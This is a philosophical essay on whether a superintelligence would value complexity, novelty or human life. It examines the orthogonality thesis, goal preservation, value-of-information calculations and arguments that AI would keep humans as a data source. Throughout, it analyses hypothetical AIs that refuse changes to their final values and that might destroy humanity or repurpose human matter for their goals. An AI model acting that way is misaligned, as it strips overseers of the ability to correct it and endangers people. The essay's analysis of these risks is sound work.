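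The second premise moves from how things have been to how they ought to be. Hume complained that writers on morality make this move without explaining it. Vidal and Delahaye do give a reason for the first of their three commands, which is that organized complexity is slow and laborious to produce, so what already exists is worth keeping. But smallpox also took a long time to appear, and hardly anybody regrets that people wiped it out. A defender could answer that smallpox destroyed more complexity than it contained. That may be true, but the defender is then already assuming that complexity is what counts, which the history was supposed to establish.

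The total entropy of the universe has also been rising, and more dependably than complexity has. If agents ought to side with whatever has been growing, they have at least as good a reason to side with disorder, so anyone who prefers complexity must have a reason other than its growth.

Vidal and Delahaye argue that their principle accounts for many things people already value, since it implies that murder is wrong, that works of art and scientific theories should be protected, and that the last few members of a species deserve special care. This is a respectable way to argue for an ethical theory, and it might persuade someone who already cares about these things. But it would give an AI that cared about none of them no reason to accept the principle.

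They do not claim the third premise. They describe a system of ethics that any intelligent being *could* adopt, and they call the question of how far evolution should guide ethics "a huge debate". Predicting that every superintelligence *will* adopt that system requires a further argument, which they don't supply.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known reason to doubt all three arguments is the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant agent and a dim one could each have nearly any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

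He concludes that nobody can assume a superintelligence will have the values people associate with wisdom, including scientific curiosity, concern for others and a taste for refined culture. He writes that it may be possible to build one that has them, but he thinks it would probably be easier to build one that cares only about calculating the digits of pi.

The thesis gets some support from Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A man who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, an AI could learn everything about life on Earth, including that destroying it would be wrong, and still have no wish to protect it.

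Bostrom does not make the thesis depend on Hume, though. Even if some beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an AI might have a desire strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, even though it pursues its goal very effectively.

Bostrom also qualifies the thesis. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that people who knew how to make a superintelligence could easily give it a goal of their choosing.

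### Why an agent would keep the goal it has

The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence that wants something very strange, but it doesn't by itself explain why the superintelligence would still want it after a few thousand years of thought. The explanation is goal preservation, an agent's tendency to refuse changes to its final values because the result would be worse by its present values.

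*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical AI that wants only to fill the universe with as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. Someone invites it to become an AI that pursues happiness. The same reasoning applies if the invitation is to value living things.

The AI thinks about what would happen. It correctly predicts that, once changed, it would be glad of the change and would never want to go back. It also predicts that it would then leave forests standing on ground where it could have made cubes. It has to decide now, while cubes are all it wants, so it compares two numbers:

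E(cubes | stay the same) and E(cubes | change)

where E means the number of cubes it expects. The first is larger, so it declines. The forests its future self would enjoy do not appear in either number, and nor does the enjoyment.

Yudkowsky and Soares put the reader in the same position by imagining a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would beg not to be cured, because a cure would mean fewer cubes, but hardly anybody would see that as a reason to take the pill.

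The AI knows what valuing life would be like and has not misunderstood anything. More intelligence would only make its prediction about the cubes more accurate. This is a serious problem for the superwisdom thesis, according to which better understanding would lead the AI to change its goal.

Bostrom lists four exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner in a deal, or because of what others want its goals to be. It might already want to become the kind of agent that has certain values, such as compassion. Or it might drop part of a complicated goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. Bostrom also notes that people sometimes change their values on purpose, as when a couple who don't particularly like children decide to have one and expect to love it. But the couple may already want to be people who love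 a child, and an AI would need a similar wish to begin with.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives an example of the exception for deals and threats. A more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer and orders it to care about ecosystems. If the maximizer agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. The maximizer agrees because that will lead to more paperclips. So an agent can come to value life for reasons unrelated to life. Humans could hardly count on this, since they would need that much power over a superintelligence.

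Petersen tries to use goal preservation against Bostrom. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom replies that such a man may be irrational in some sense but could still be highly intelligent. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's version, in which a woman, Hortense, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that Hortense fails to preserve her goals and is therefore irrational even by Bostrom's standard.

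The argument about Hortense seems right, but it only rules out goals that keep changing. It doesn't rule out an AI that wants titanium cubes every day of the week.

### Possible goals and likely ones

Defenders of convergence can accept that a superintelligence whose goal is to make cubes is possible and still doubt that one will ever exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes two meanings of "orthogonality". The weaker claim is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation, and the stronger is that it is about equally likely to come with any of them. According to the essay, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, meant the weaker claim in his defence of orthogonality, but readers naturally hear the stronger one.

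The reply is sound but limited. The people who build a superintelligence will have purposes of their own, and it may pick up values from the human writing it learns from, so its goals will not be random. If the weaker claim is true, it refutes the prediction that *every* superintelligence must value complexity, but someone could still hold that *most* would. They would then have to explain why training tends to produce that value, because they could no longer say that intelligence alone produces it.

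Another reply is that moral truths may exist and may motivate whoever understands them. Häggström lists three requirements for this. There must be an objectively true morality (moral realism). Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover it (a form of moral cognitivism). And any such agent that knows it must act on it (a form of moral internalism). He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts, and he is sceptical of the whole, but he doesn't think anybody can give it a probability of zero.

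If all three parts held, a superintelligence that wanted only cubes would stop wanting them, unless there were a moral reason to want them. Goal preservation would not prevent this, because understanding the moral truth would be enough to change what it wanted.

Bostrom suggests that an agent could be superb at planning yet lack whatever faculty one needs to understand moral facts fully. That is possible for an AI that is intelligent in his narrow sense. It is less plausible for a superintelligence that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task, if understanding morality is one of those tasks and humans can do it.

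### Müller and Cannon's challenge

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine the standard argument that AI might wipe out humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept each premise on its own, but they think "intelligence" changes meaning between the two, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. To escape control, an AI would need general intelligence of the kind humans have, but the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

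Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who worry about AI suppose that it might realize that it cannot win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Since these thoughts already require it to look beyond the board, Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also consider whether winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, or whether some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

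They consider whether the AI might see that its goal is bad and not care. They allow that this is possible but say the claim would need its own argument, since some philosophers hold that really knowing what is right brings some motivation to do it.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals. But the superintelligence could judge whether another goal would be better only by the standard of its present goal. A paperclip maximizer that wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips.

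He also distinguishes two senses in which a thought could be accessible to an AI. The AI might be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it might be able to come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe so. It can likewise consider whether killing all humans would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it will conclude that killing them isn't bad in itself. If "bad" means "causes suffering", it may agree that killing them is bad and do it anyway.

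This answers the claim that a superintelligence would be unable to think about ethics if it kept its goal. It is less convincing as proof that thinking about ethics would change nothing, because it depends on the AI having a single, settled final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer could not see that ecosystems are more worthwhile. Häggström answered that if it could, its goal was never really to maximize paperclips. He now concedes that this reply is a little circular, since it depends on such stable final goals being possible.

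Häggström suspects that humans change their goals so readily because they are confused about what those goals are. An AI could be confused too, and might then revise its values a good deal as it thought about them. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles somewhere. If orthogonality holds, it could settle almost anywhere. If the Tall Order holds, it can settle in only one place. There might also be a moderate number of places, with the starting point determining which one the AI reaches. The prediction about complexity holds only if every starting point leads to the same goal and that goal is to value complexity or life.

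### Whether a moral truth would favour humans

Even if there is a moral truth and a superintelligence would find and obey it, that truth might have little to do with complexity or life. One candidate is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that what matters is total pleasure minus suffering. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* which says that, if this view were true, the AI would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are almost certainly a poor arrangement for this purpose, so the AI would rearrange their matter into a better one.

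If the best arrangement is always the same, the universe would become one repeated pattern, with almost no variety. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and turn the other hundred billion or so galaxies into hedonium. People might be able to secure this if they could choose the AI's values, but an AI that simply did what was best would have no reason to leave them a galaxy.

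Müller and Cannon mention some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse that view and say that extinction might not involve harming anybody. Petersen's approach is more favorable to people because it takes their goals into account directly. But his AI makes the goals of "all creatures" coherent, and humans are a small minority of those creatures.

If the moral truth is about complexity, how humans fare depends on how the complexity of different things is combined. Vidal and Delahaye, who measure complexity as "depth", describe five ways to do this and do not choose between them. An AI could maximize the depth of the universe as a whole, the sum of the depths of its parts, the product of those depths, the depth of the least complex part, or the depth of the most complex part. An AI that cared only about the most complex part might devote all its resources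 to itself. One that cared about the whole would see little value in near-duplicates because, as they point out, two identical books together are hardly deeper than one.

They also recognize that a strict reading of their principle would make a genius worth more than an average person. They avoid this by giving all humans equal rights, arguing that unequal rights would create serious social and political difficulties and that equality suits democracy better. A superintelligence that didn't need human society wouldn't face those difficulties. They also accept that preserving what a thing does can sometimes be as good as preserving the thing. Their example is the vacuum-tube computer, which nobody misses now that other machines can do the same work. If an AI could do everything humans do, it could apply the same reasoning to humans.

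*The Superwisdom Thesis* is much more hopeful about humans in particular, but it doesn't expect a superintelligence to want all of them. The essay treats a population of eight billion as a source of dysfunction and expects a wise superintelligence to favour isolated, self-sustaining communities, including villages of 500 to 5,000 people, networks of up to 100,000, and small nations. It predicts that the population will fall through lower birth rates, economic change and voluntary migration, and it regards this as part of preserving humanity.

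## Whether the need to learn would become a love of novelty

An AI that wants only titanium cubes may be unmoved by every argument that living things are worth having, but it still has to find out where the titanium is. Some people think this practical need would do what moral reflection could not. They argue:

1. No agent can achieve much without investigating things it does not understand.
2. Some knowledge pays off in ways nobody could have foreseen, so an agent that investigated only when it could see a use would miss a great deal.
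3. To get that knowledge, an agent has to enjoy finding things out for its own sake.
4. A superintelligence would therefore delight in novelty, and one that somehow lacked this delight would give it to itself.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for over two thousand years before anyone used them to protect bank payments.

Animals seem to work as the third step describes. The psychology paper *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that seeking information matters so much for learning and long-term reward that it has acquired a value of its own. On this view, boredom is a useful signal that it may be time to try something else. According to Scientific American's *How the Science of Curiosity Boosts Learning*, scientists now believe that the urge to learn can be critical even, and perhaps especially, when it brings no immediate benefit.

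An AI that investigates only to make cubes will stop once it has learned what making cubes requires. If the need to learn always became a love of novelty, every superintelligence would instead value novelty for its own sake.

### Curious behaviour without curiosity

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the third step wrongly assumes an agent must either love discovery or never investigate anything. An agent can also investigate because it expects the results to be useful.

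*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an earlier forum essay, distinguishes three meanings of "curiosity". It can mean something people enjoy and care about for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, or a set of behaviours that help them work out how the world works, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until they can explain it. A successful AI needs the behaviours, but it could have them without the drive or the enjoyment.

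The essay makes the same point about survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee can work out that it will fail if a truck hits it, and keep away from trucks without being afraid of them.

People sometimes investigate without curiosity too. A woman about to buy a flat may read forty pages of the lease closely, then forget it all with relief once she has signed.

### What a piece of information is worth

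The calculation that could take the place of curiosity is the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before making a choice. It is the expected utility of the best act chosen after learning, minus that of the best act chosen now:

VOI = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here e is a possible result of looking, P(e) is its probability, a is an available act, and U(a) is how good the act's outcome is by the agent's own values. E stands for expected value.

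Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that treasure worth 1,000 lies under an odd-looking patch of ground, and digging costs 8. Digging without investigating first has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 − 8 = 2. Walking away is worth 0, so the best choice now is to dig.

A perfect detector would show treasure 1 percent of the time, and the agent would then dig and gain 992. The other 99 percent of the time, the agent would walk away. Choosing with the detector is therefore worth 0.01 × 992 = 9.92, and the detector itself is worth 9.92 − 2 = 7.92.

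The detector doesn't make treasure any more likely. The whole 7.92 comes from holes the agent no longer digs for nothing, since it saves 8 in 99 percent of cases. If digging were free, the agent would dig whatever the detector showed, and the detector would be worth nothing. (If the figures are in money and the agent is indifferent to risk, 7.92 is also the most it should pay to use the detector. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* treats that price as a separate measure, because the two can differ for an agent that cares about risk.)

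Once the agent knows the answer, checking again has no value, because a second reading of the same patch couldn't change what the agent does. If the detector shows no treasure, an agent with no other reason to care about the patch will never look at it again.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for an agent with coherent preferences. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and identifies a forerunner of it in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. After getting the information, the agent can still do whatever it would have done without it, so it expects to do at least as well. It expects to do better only if the information might change its choice.

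Good's theorem therefore gives a cube-maker a reason to gather information that takes no time or resources to get, but only if the information might affect its plans.

### Payoffs nobody foresees

A defender of the argument can object that the digger already knew about the treasure and the odds. Many real discoveries come from exploring with nothing particular in mind, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate the value of that exploration beforehand.

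Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people's sense of what is worth investigating comes from experience, much of it their ancestors'. People are very curious about a strange squawking in the bathroom, slightly curious about discoloured soil, and not at all curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist. An AI could study the cases in which idle investigation proved useful, treat "information that turns out useful for non-obvious reasons" as a category, and estimate how often and where it turns up.

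Suppose an AI has investigated 10,000 small oddities, using one unit of effort on each. Nearly all of them were worthless, but 20 were each worth 2,000 units of effort. That averages 4 units per oddity, so the AI should investigate the next one even though it has no idea what it will find. With more experience, it might learn that noises are worth investigating more often than stains.

Human curiosity is not obviously better than this at leading people to useful knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people long thought an angry Thor was a great explanation of lightning, while the physics, which is far more useful, often bores students today. Evolution has been too slow to adapt people's sense of wonder to modern science.

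But a track record helps only if future surprises are somewhat like past ones. Some possibilities may be so unfamiliar that an AI can't assign them a definite probability. The philosophy paper *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one who can say only that a chance is between 1 and 20 percent. Such an agent has no guarantee that gathering evidence is the right choice, even when it takes no time or resources.

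A rule would fill the gap as well as the love of discovery that a defender could say the AI needs. The AI could set aside one percent of its time for things that look pointless, on the grounds that this has worked before, without having any feelings about them.

### Two levers

Boredom also seems to stop people from doing the same thing forever when something better may be available. The corresponding calculation is a trade-off between exploring (trying options to learn about them) and exploiting (using the best option found so far).

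Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers. The left one always gives a reward of 6. The right one gives either 10 every time or nothing every time, and the agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it gives 10. A single pull of the right lever is worth 3 on average, so an agent with only one pull should choose the left.

An agent with n pulls could instead try the right lever once and then keep to whichever lever is better. This is worth

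0.3 × 10n + 0.7 × 6(n − 1) = 7.2n − 4.2

while pulling only the left lever is worth 6n. Trying the right lever is the better plan if the agent has at least four pulls. With a hundred pulls, it can expect 715.8 instead of 600.

After one pull of the right lever, the agent knows everything about the machine. It will pull the same lever 99 more times, because it would gain nothing by varying its choice. Real slot machines pay different amounts from one pull to the next, so learning about them takes many more tries. Even so, it makes sense to explore mostly at the start, while there is still time to use what one learns. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) raises the possibility that, for this reason, people become more tolerant of repetition as they age.

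### A galaxy of cheesecake

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the same trade-off for a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate the tastiest recipe in advance, so it has to make cheesecakes and try them.

A superintelligence that wanted to eat the best possible cheesecake would spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, never making the same one twice. Once it expected only negligible improvement from trying more, it would turn all the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that one until the end of time.

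This AI tried many different things in its first million years only to find the right recipe, though a visitor at the time might have thought it loved variety. The search took one galaxy, a billionth of its resources. The AI knows that a human would find the rest of its life unbearably dull, and it doesn't care. Its technology isn't backward either, because it used the same galaxy to try every technology with the slightest chance of helping.

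Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake example describes the best policy for an agent that values the number of cheesecakes, weighted by tastiness, and doesn't mind repetition. They do not expect a real superintelligence to want cheesecake. If the AI enjoyed each kind of cheesecake less the more often it had eaten it, it would keep varying them forever, but something like boredom would have been among its values from the start. If the world kept changing, perhaps because rivals kept inventing new weapons, the AI would have to keep learning, but it would still have no reason to enjoy learning.

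Yudkowsky's earlier essay uses a paperclip-maker instead of the cheesecake-eater. The paperclip-maker at first thinks a lot about better ways to make paperclips and collect resources from stars, then less and less as the improvements get smaller. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* objects that discovery is partly random and that there are always better search methods to find. This may well be true, but a new discovery could still add fewer paperclips than the paperclip-maker would give up by searching for it.

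Yudkowsky thinks humans want a "steady trickle of mid-level novelty" for its own sake. They don't get bored with breathing, but they do get bored with a video game level they have played too many times, even if the colour of the pixels changes. He doesn't think every rational agent would acquire this taste from having to trade off exploring against exploiting, since following it is not the most efficient way to explore.

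Another commenter doubts that most humans love novelty either, because plenty of people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. If that is right, the need to explore has not reliably produced a love of novelty even in humans, so it would be odd to expect it to do so in every superintelligence.

### Curiosity as a product of training

Still, evolution seems to have made many animals want a useful behaviour for its own sake, and training might do the same to an AI. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* says that information-seeking may have acquired its value through an individual's development instead of through evolution. That would be a closer parallel to training, but the paper presents it as a reasonable supposition, not a finding.

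Yudkowsky and Soares concede that large language models may end up with some useful strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did. An AI that earned rewards early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information, but they think these would very probably not look like human curiosity.

They are probably right about that, but the argument they are answering only requires that an AI delight in novelty, even if it does so in a way no human would recognize. The mismatch matters more for whether that delight would protect humanity, since an AI with an alien kind of curiosity might be thrilled by unusual software errors and indifferent to people.

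One commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* expects powerful AIs to have a curiosity drive by default. The commenter accepts that a superintelligence could use planning to decide when to act curiously, but asks how it would become one in the first place. A system that can't yet plan well might improve much faster if it finds new things rewarding in themselves, because it can then practise without waiting to succeed at anything else. Developers would therefore have a reason to include such a drive whatever they wanted the AI for.

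Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, give this some support. They model an agent in which one strategy seeks reward, another seeks information regardless of reward, and the two compete for control. In simulations of problems like the one with the levers, the agent did better than standard methods, especially when rewards were rare. The paper is a preprint and its tasks are very simple, but the result counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a purely instrumental calculation is the most efficient way to do what curiosity does. Calculating the value of information exactly can take more computing power than an agent has, so a simple drive to seek information may sometimes work better than an approximate calculation.

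*AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* gives reasons to expect that the need to learn would not become a love of novelty. It argues that curiosity emerges only when the world contains enough novelty to make learning worthwhile, but not so much that what an agent learns is never useful later. The agent also has to remember what it finds and live long enough to benefit from it.

Many of the pressures on animals do not apply to software. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but a company could copy everything one robot cat had learned into another in seconds. Robots could also pool their experience and learn from the enormous amount of video of humans doing things, including reckless stunts that no robot would then need to repeat.

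The essay also describes a fleet of robots, each of which commits to a single theory of the world and acts on it until it succeeds or destroys itself. The fleet learns from the results, so it may explore extremely well as a whole even though every robot in it is closed-minded.

Whether a superintelligence would love novelty therefore seems to depend on how its developers train it, not on its intelligence alone. This seriously weakens the prediction that every superintelligence would love novelty, but it is much less of a problem for Musk's proposal to build an AI that does.

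### Whether an AI would give up its curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares say that even if training produced an AI with a drive to discover things, the AI might well choose to replace the drive with a calculation, which would do the useful work without distractions such as pointless puzzle games. They argue that an agent with limited resources can get more of what it wants by using them well, even if it doesn't value efficiency for its own sake.

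They argue convincingly that an AI without curiosity would not add it. They compare adding it to taking a drug that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. The drug would not make you any better at buying groceries, and you might get stuck in the car park opening and closing the door.

Goal preservation would keep an already curious AI from ceasing to value discovery, just as it would keep a cube-maker from starting to value forests. If the AI wants discoveries for their own sake, it will probably expect to make fewer of them without its curiosity, because it would then learn only what served its other goals. It may also value puzzle games for their own sake, though a cube-maker would consider them a waste of time. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this in a footnote, where they limit the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that "don't otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional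 way".

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is much more plausible if the AI's curiosity is not a final value. A man on a diet may gladly take a pill that ends his craving for biscuits. He would probably refuse one that ended his love for his children, even if it would save him a lot of time and money. An AI's curiosity could be like the craving or like the love. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a basic drive from the mental machinery that endorses it, and training might produce the drive without the endorsement.

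An AI could also want both cubes and discoveries. Deleting its curiosity would get it more cubes, but it would judge the deletion by both values. It would usually gain little, because it could explore less whenever it thought the extra cubes were worth the lost discoveries. Deletion would make sense if its curiosity were a compulsion it couldn't otherwise control.

Even an AI that kept its curiosity might change what it was curious about. Someone who loves learning might be glad to lose her interest in celebrity gossip, because she would have more time for astronomy. An AI that valued understanding might drop its interest in people for the same reason.

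## Whether humans would be kept as a source of information

An AI that had lost interest in people might still have a use for them. Some people who think a superintelligence would spare humanity do not rely on it being curious or loving complexity. They argue that an AI with any goal, even making cubes, would keep humans alive because it could learn things from them that it could not learn anywhere else.

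If the argument works, it supports the prediction about every superintelligence. But it gives humans only instrumental value, so they would stay protected only if the AI never finished learning from them.

### Learning as compression

The argument starts from the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more intelligence, and it treats intelligence as skill at compression. If an agent gives an observation probability p before seeing it, a good code needs −log₂ p bits to record it. A forecaster who gives rain a 50 percent chance needs 1 bit to record a wet day, while one who gives it 90 percent needs only 0.15. If the second forecaster's predictions are reliable, she understands the weather better and can record it in fewer bits. An AI would therefore become more intelligent by encountering things whose patterns it has not yet found, and finding those patterns.

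The link between prediction and compression is sound, but finding a pattern is useful to an agent only if it might change what the agent does. The argument therefore works only if human civilization contains patterns that matter for making cubes.

### What simulation can teach

An AI might try to learn from simulations instead of living people. Those who think it would keep humans as a source of information answer that it would learn nothing new from a simulation, because it would only be working out the consequences of what it put in. A program that plays chess against itself, for example, discovers consequences of rules it had from the beginning. On this view, complexity that nobody has simulated is a scarce resource. Most of the universe is empty, stars and gas planets are fairly simple, and the largest known source of complexity is life on Earth, including human civilization.

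"Nothing new" is too strong, because an agent with limited time to think can learn by working out what follows from what it already knows. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, by the journalist Corey Powell (2019), mentions AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and quickly became the best player in the world. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best moves in every position, but people knew the rules for centuries without finding many of those moves.

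Simulation can't supply brute facts, though. An AI can't learn which language people speak in Lima by playing chess. Prospect's *Are there any humans left on the internet?* attributes the recent leaps in AI to material that humans made, and suggests that progress might slow or stop without them. This is some evidence that AI systems needed people's writing to get started, but weaker evidence that a system which had already read all of it would need more.

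Another problem with the case for keeping humans is that much of what an AI could learn only from living people is historical accident, which is a poor guide to anything else. Knowledge of how rumours spread or markets crash would be more useful elsewhere, but an AI could probably learn that from a moderate number of cases and then explore variations in simulation.

### Unpredictable people

The forum essay *AI Needs Us?* argues that no model of humanity could replace humanity, because a model, like a map, always leaves something out. It assumes that a superintelligence would want to know as much as possible, on the grounds that knowledge brings power and that the AI will already have solved most of its other problems.

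The essay suggests that a human life may have no description much shorter than itself, just as a string of coin tosses has none. It adds that human society is probably what Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what it will do any faster than by running it step by step.

It also appeals to chaos, in which tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin a forecast, and cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about billiard balls. By the ninth collision, a forecaster has to allow for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and by the 56th, for every particle in the universe. As an illustration, if each collision multiplied the error by ten, someone who measured a ball's position to a billionth of its width would be wrong by a whole width after nine collisions. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast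 by only three collisions.

Human societies are probably chaotic, so an AI might predict next week's traffic very well and have no idea what anyone will believe in 300 years. But chaos also limits what the AI could learn by keeping people and watching them. It would see only one outcome, and a slightly different start would have led to another, so it could infer little about what to expect elsewhere.

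Unpredictability doesn't make something worth studying, either. One commenter on the essay points out that the only way to know more digits of pi is to keep computing them. An AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would then build larger and larger computers, and it could make them from the atoms in human bodies.

The essay replies that an AI must value learning about increasingly complex things to become superintelligent, so it would rather study humanity than pi. But the argument then depends on the AI valuing complexity, when it was supposed to work without that assumption. The need to learn doesn't by itself make an AI value complexity.

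*AI Needs Us?* accepts that an AI could use a coarse model of people for routine tasks, and statistics for some others, rather than exact predictions. But it argues that a small invention or a shift in culture could make such a model's predictions wrong, and that the rare events in a complex system are often the critical ones.

The risk of being surprised by a human invention is a good reason for a superintelligence to keep watching people if it has to live with them. An insurance company studies hurricanes because it can't prevent them, and if it could, it would have little reason to preserve some for research. Similarly, a superintelligence could remove the risk of surprise by getting rid of humanity, and would then no longer need to study people to guard against their inventions.

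The essay also raises an ethical problem from Iain M. Banks's novels: a simulation accurate enough to stand in for people might contain conscious people, and switching it off would kill them. Because a cube-making AI has no conscience, this wouldn't trouble it, though it might trouble an AI that had one.

### Records and samples

A record of humanity might give the AI most of what it wanted. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, estimated that 10^15 bits could hold a human brain and 10^18 bits a person with a body and immediate surroundings. Recording eight billion people with their bodies and surroundings would therefore take 8 × 10^27 bits. If a hundred atoms can store a bit, as he supposed, that would require about 16 tonnes of carbon, or about 16 kilograms for the brains alone.

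These are rough guesses, and nobody knows how to scan a living brain in such detail. A record of what a person does would be far smaller. Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter Caltech research which found that a human's information throughput is about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in much more. Eighty years at that rate comes to about three gigabytes. An AI couldn't bring anyone back from such a record, but for many purposes it might not need to.

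A defender can reply that a record stops on the day the AI makes it. To find out what people would have done next, the AI would have to simulate them. Moravec expects this to be easy for the powerful minds of the future, which could replay human history many times and in many variations. In an interview on Elon University's website, he says that preserving people this way would use very little of the machines' resources, and that they could use data compression to remove redundant and unimportant details. Irreducibility doesn't help the defender, because it only means that the AI has to run the process, which it could do without living people.

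Another commenter on *AI Needs Us?* says the AI would need some real humans to calibrate its simulations, but could do without them once it had succeeded. The essay's author doubts that it could succeed.

Even then, calibration might not require many people. To estimate what share of people would do something to within one percentage point, 19 times out of 20, a pollster needs a random sample of about 9,600. That number is practically the same for a country of ten million as for the whole world.

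Small samples usually miss rare people, however. If one person in a hundred million has some remarkable ability, about 80 people alive today have it, and a sample of 9,600 will almost certainly include none of them. Kanad Chakrabarti (2025), in a letter asking future AIs to spare life on Earth, writes that a few people among the billions may produce startlingly original work, and that most of the others sustain the civilization that makes this possible. This is a better reason than most for keeping billions of people rather than a village, but it holds only if a superintelligence would also find the work startling.

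### Better things to study

Even an AI that needed new material would keep humans as a source only if it preferred them to everything else it could study or make. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* argues that humans would come nowhere near the maximum on any concrete measure of learning truths. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI could build other minds to study.

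A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* argues more generally that things that happen to exist, including rocks, stars and humanity, were never designed to be interesting, so an AI that can make things to order will usually make better ones.

Defenders answer that whatever the AI makes or controls will contain patterns the AI put there. Studying such things would be like training a language model on text another language model wrote. An AI that wants data free of its own patterns should therefore leave people alone. It might depart from Earth unnoticed, build its factories around other stars, and leave a small part of itself behind to watch.

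Interfering with people can reduce what an observer learns from them. An anthropologist who pays villagers to perform a ritual, for example, will learn less about what the ritual means to them. But makers don't always know what they have made, and a programmer can be surprised by the output of ten lines of their own code. Scientists also interfere on purpose to find out what causes what. If doctors only watched people who chose to take a drug, they couldn't tell whether the drug worked or whether healthier people had chosen it, so they assign it at random. An AI could have the same reason to experiment on people, and could leave one group untouched for comparison.

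Some defenders think humans already show that power brings a wish to preserve complexity. People protect wilderness, leave some isolated islanders in the Indian Ocean alone, and sterilize probes bound for Mars. The probes are a good example of preserving a source of information, because scientists don't want to mistake bacteria carried from Earth for Martian life. The islanders are a weaker example, because outsiders keep away largely to protect them from fatal diseases, not to preserve data about them.

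*Will Future Civilizations Bother to Excavate Our Remains?* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) gives a reason to doubt the trend. All civilizations read the texts their ancestors left, Landau-Taylor writes, but the systematic study of ancient objects and sites is almost unique to the modern West. If he is right, even most human civilizations have left a great deal of information about humans unstudied.

### A rival from elsewhere

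None of this explains why a paperclip-maker in particular would need to know about people. Defenders suggest that it might one day meet another superintelligence with a different goal, such as making screwdrivers, and that the one that had learned slightly more might win. They argue that the paperclip-maker would be foolish to destroy human civilization if there is any chance that it contains a useful pattern.

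A tiny chance of saving a universe full of paperclips could be worth a lot to a paperclip-maximizing AI. Chakrabarti suggests more specifically that humans are a real example of an evolved, advanced species, so they might provide useful evidence about any others the AI meets. An AI with only one example would have good reason to study it carefully, but studying it for longer would not provide a second example.

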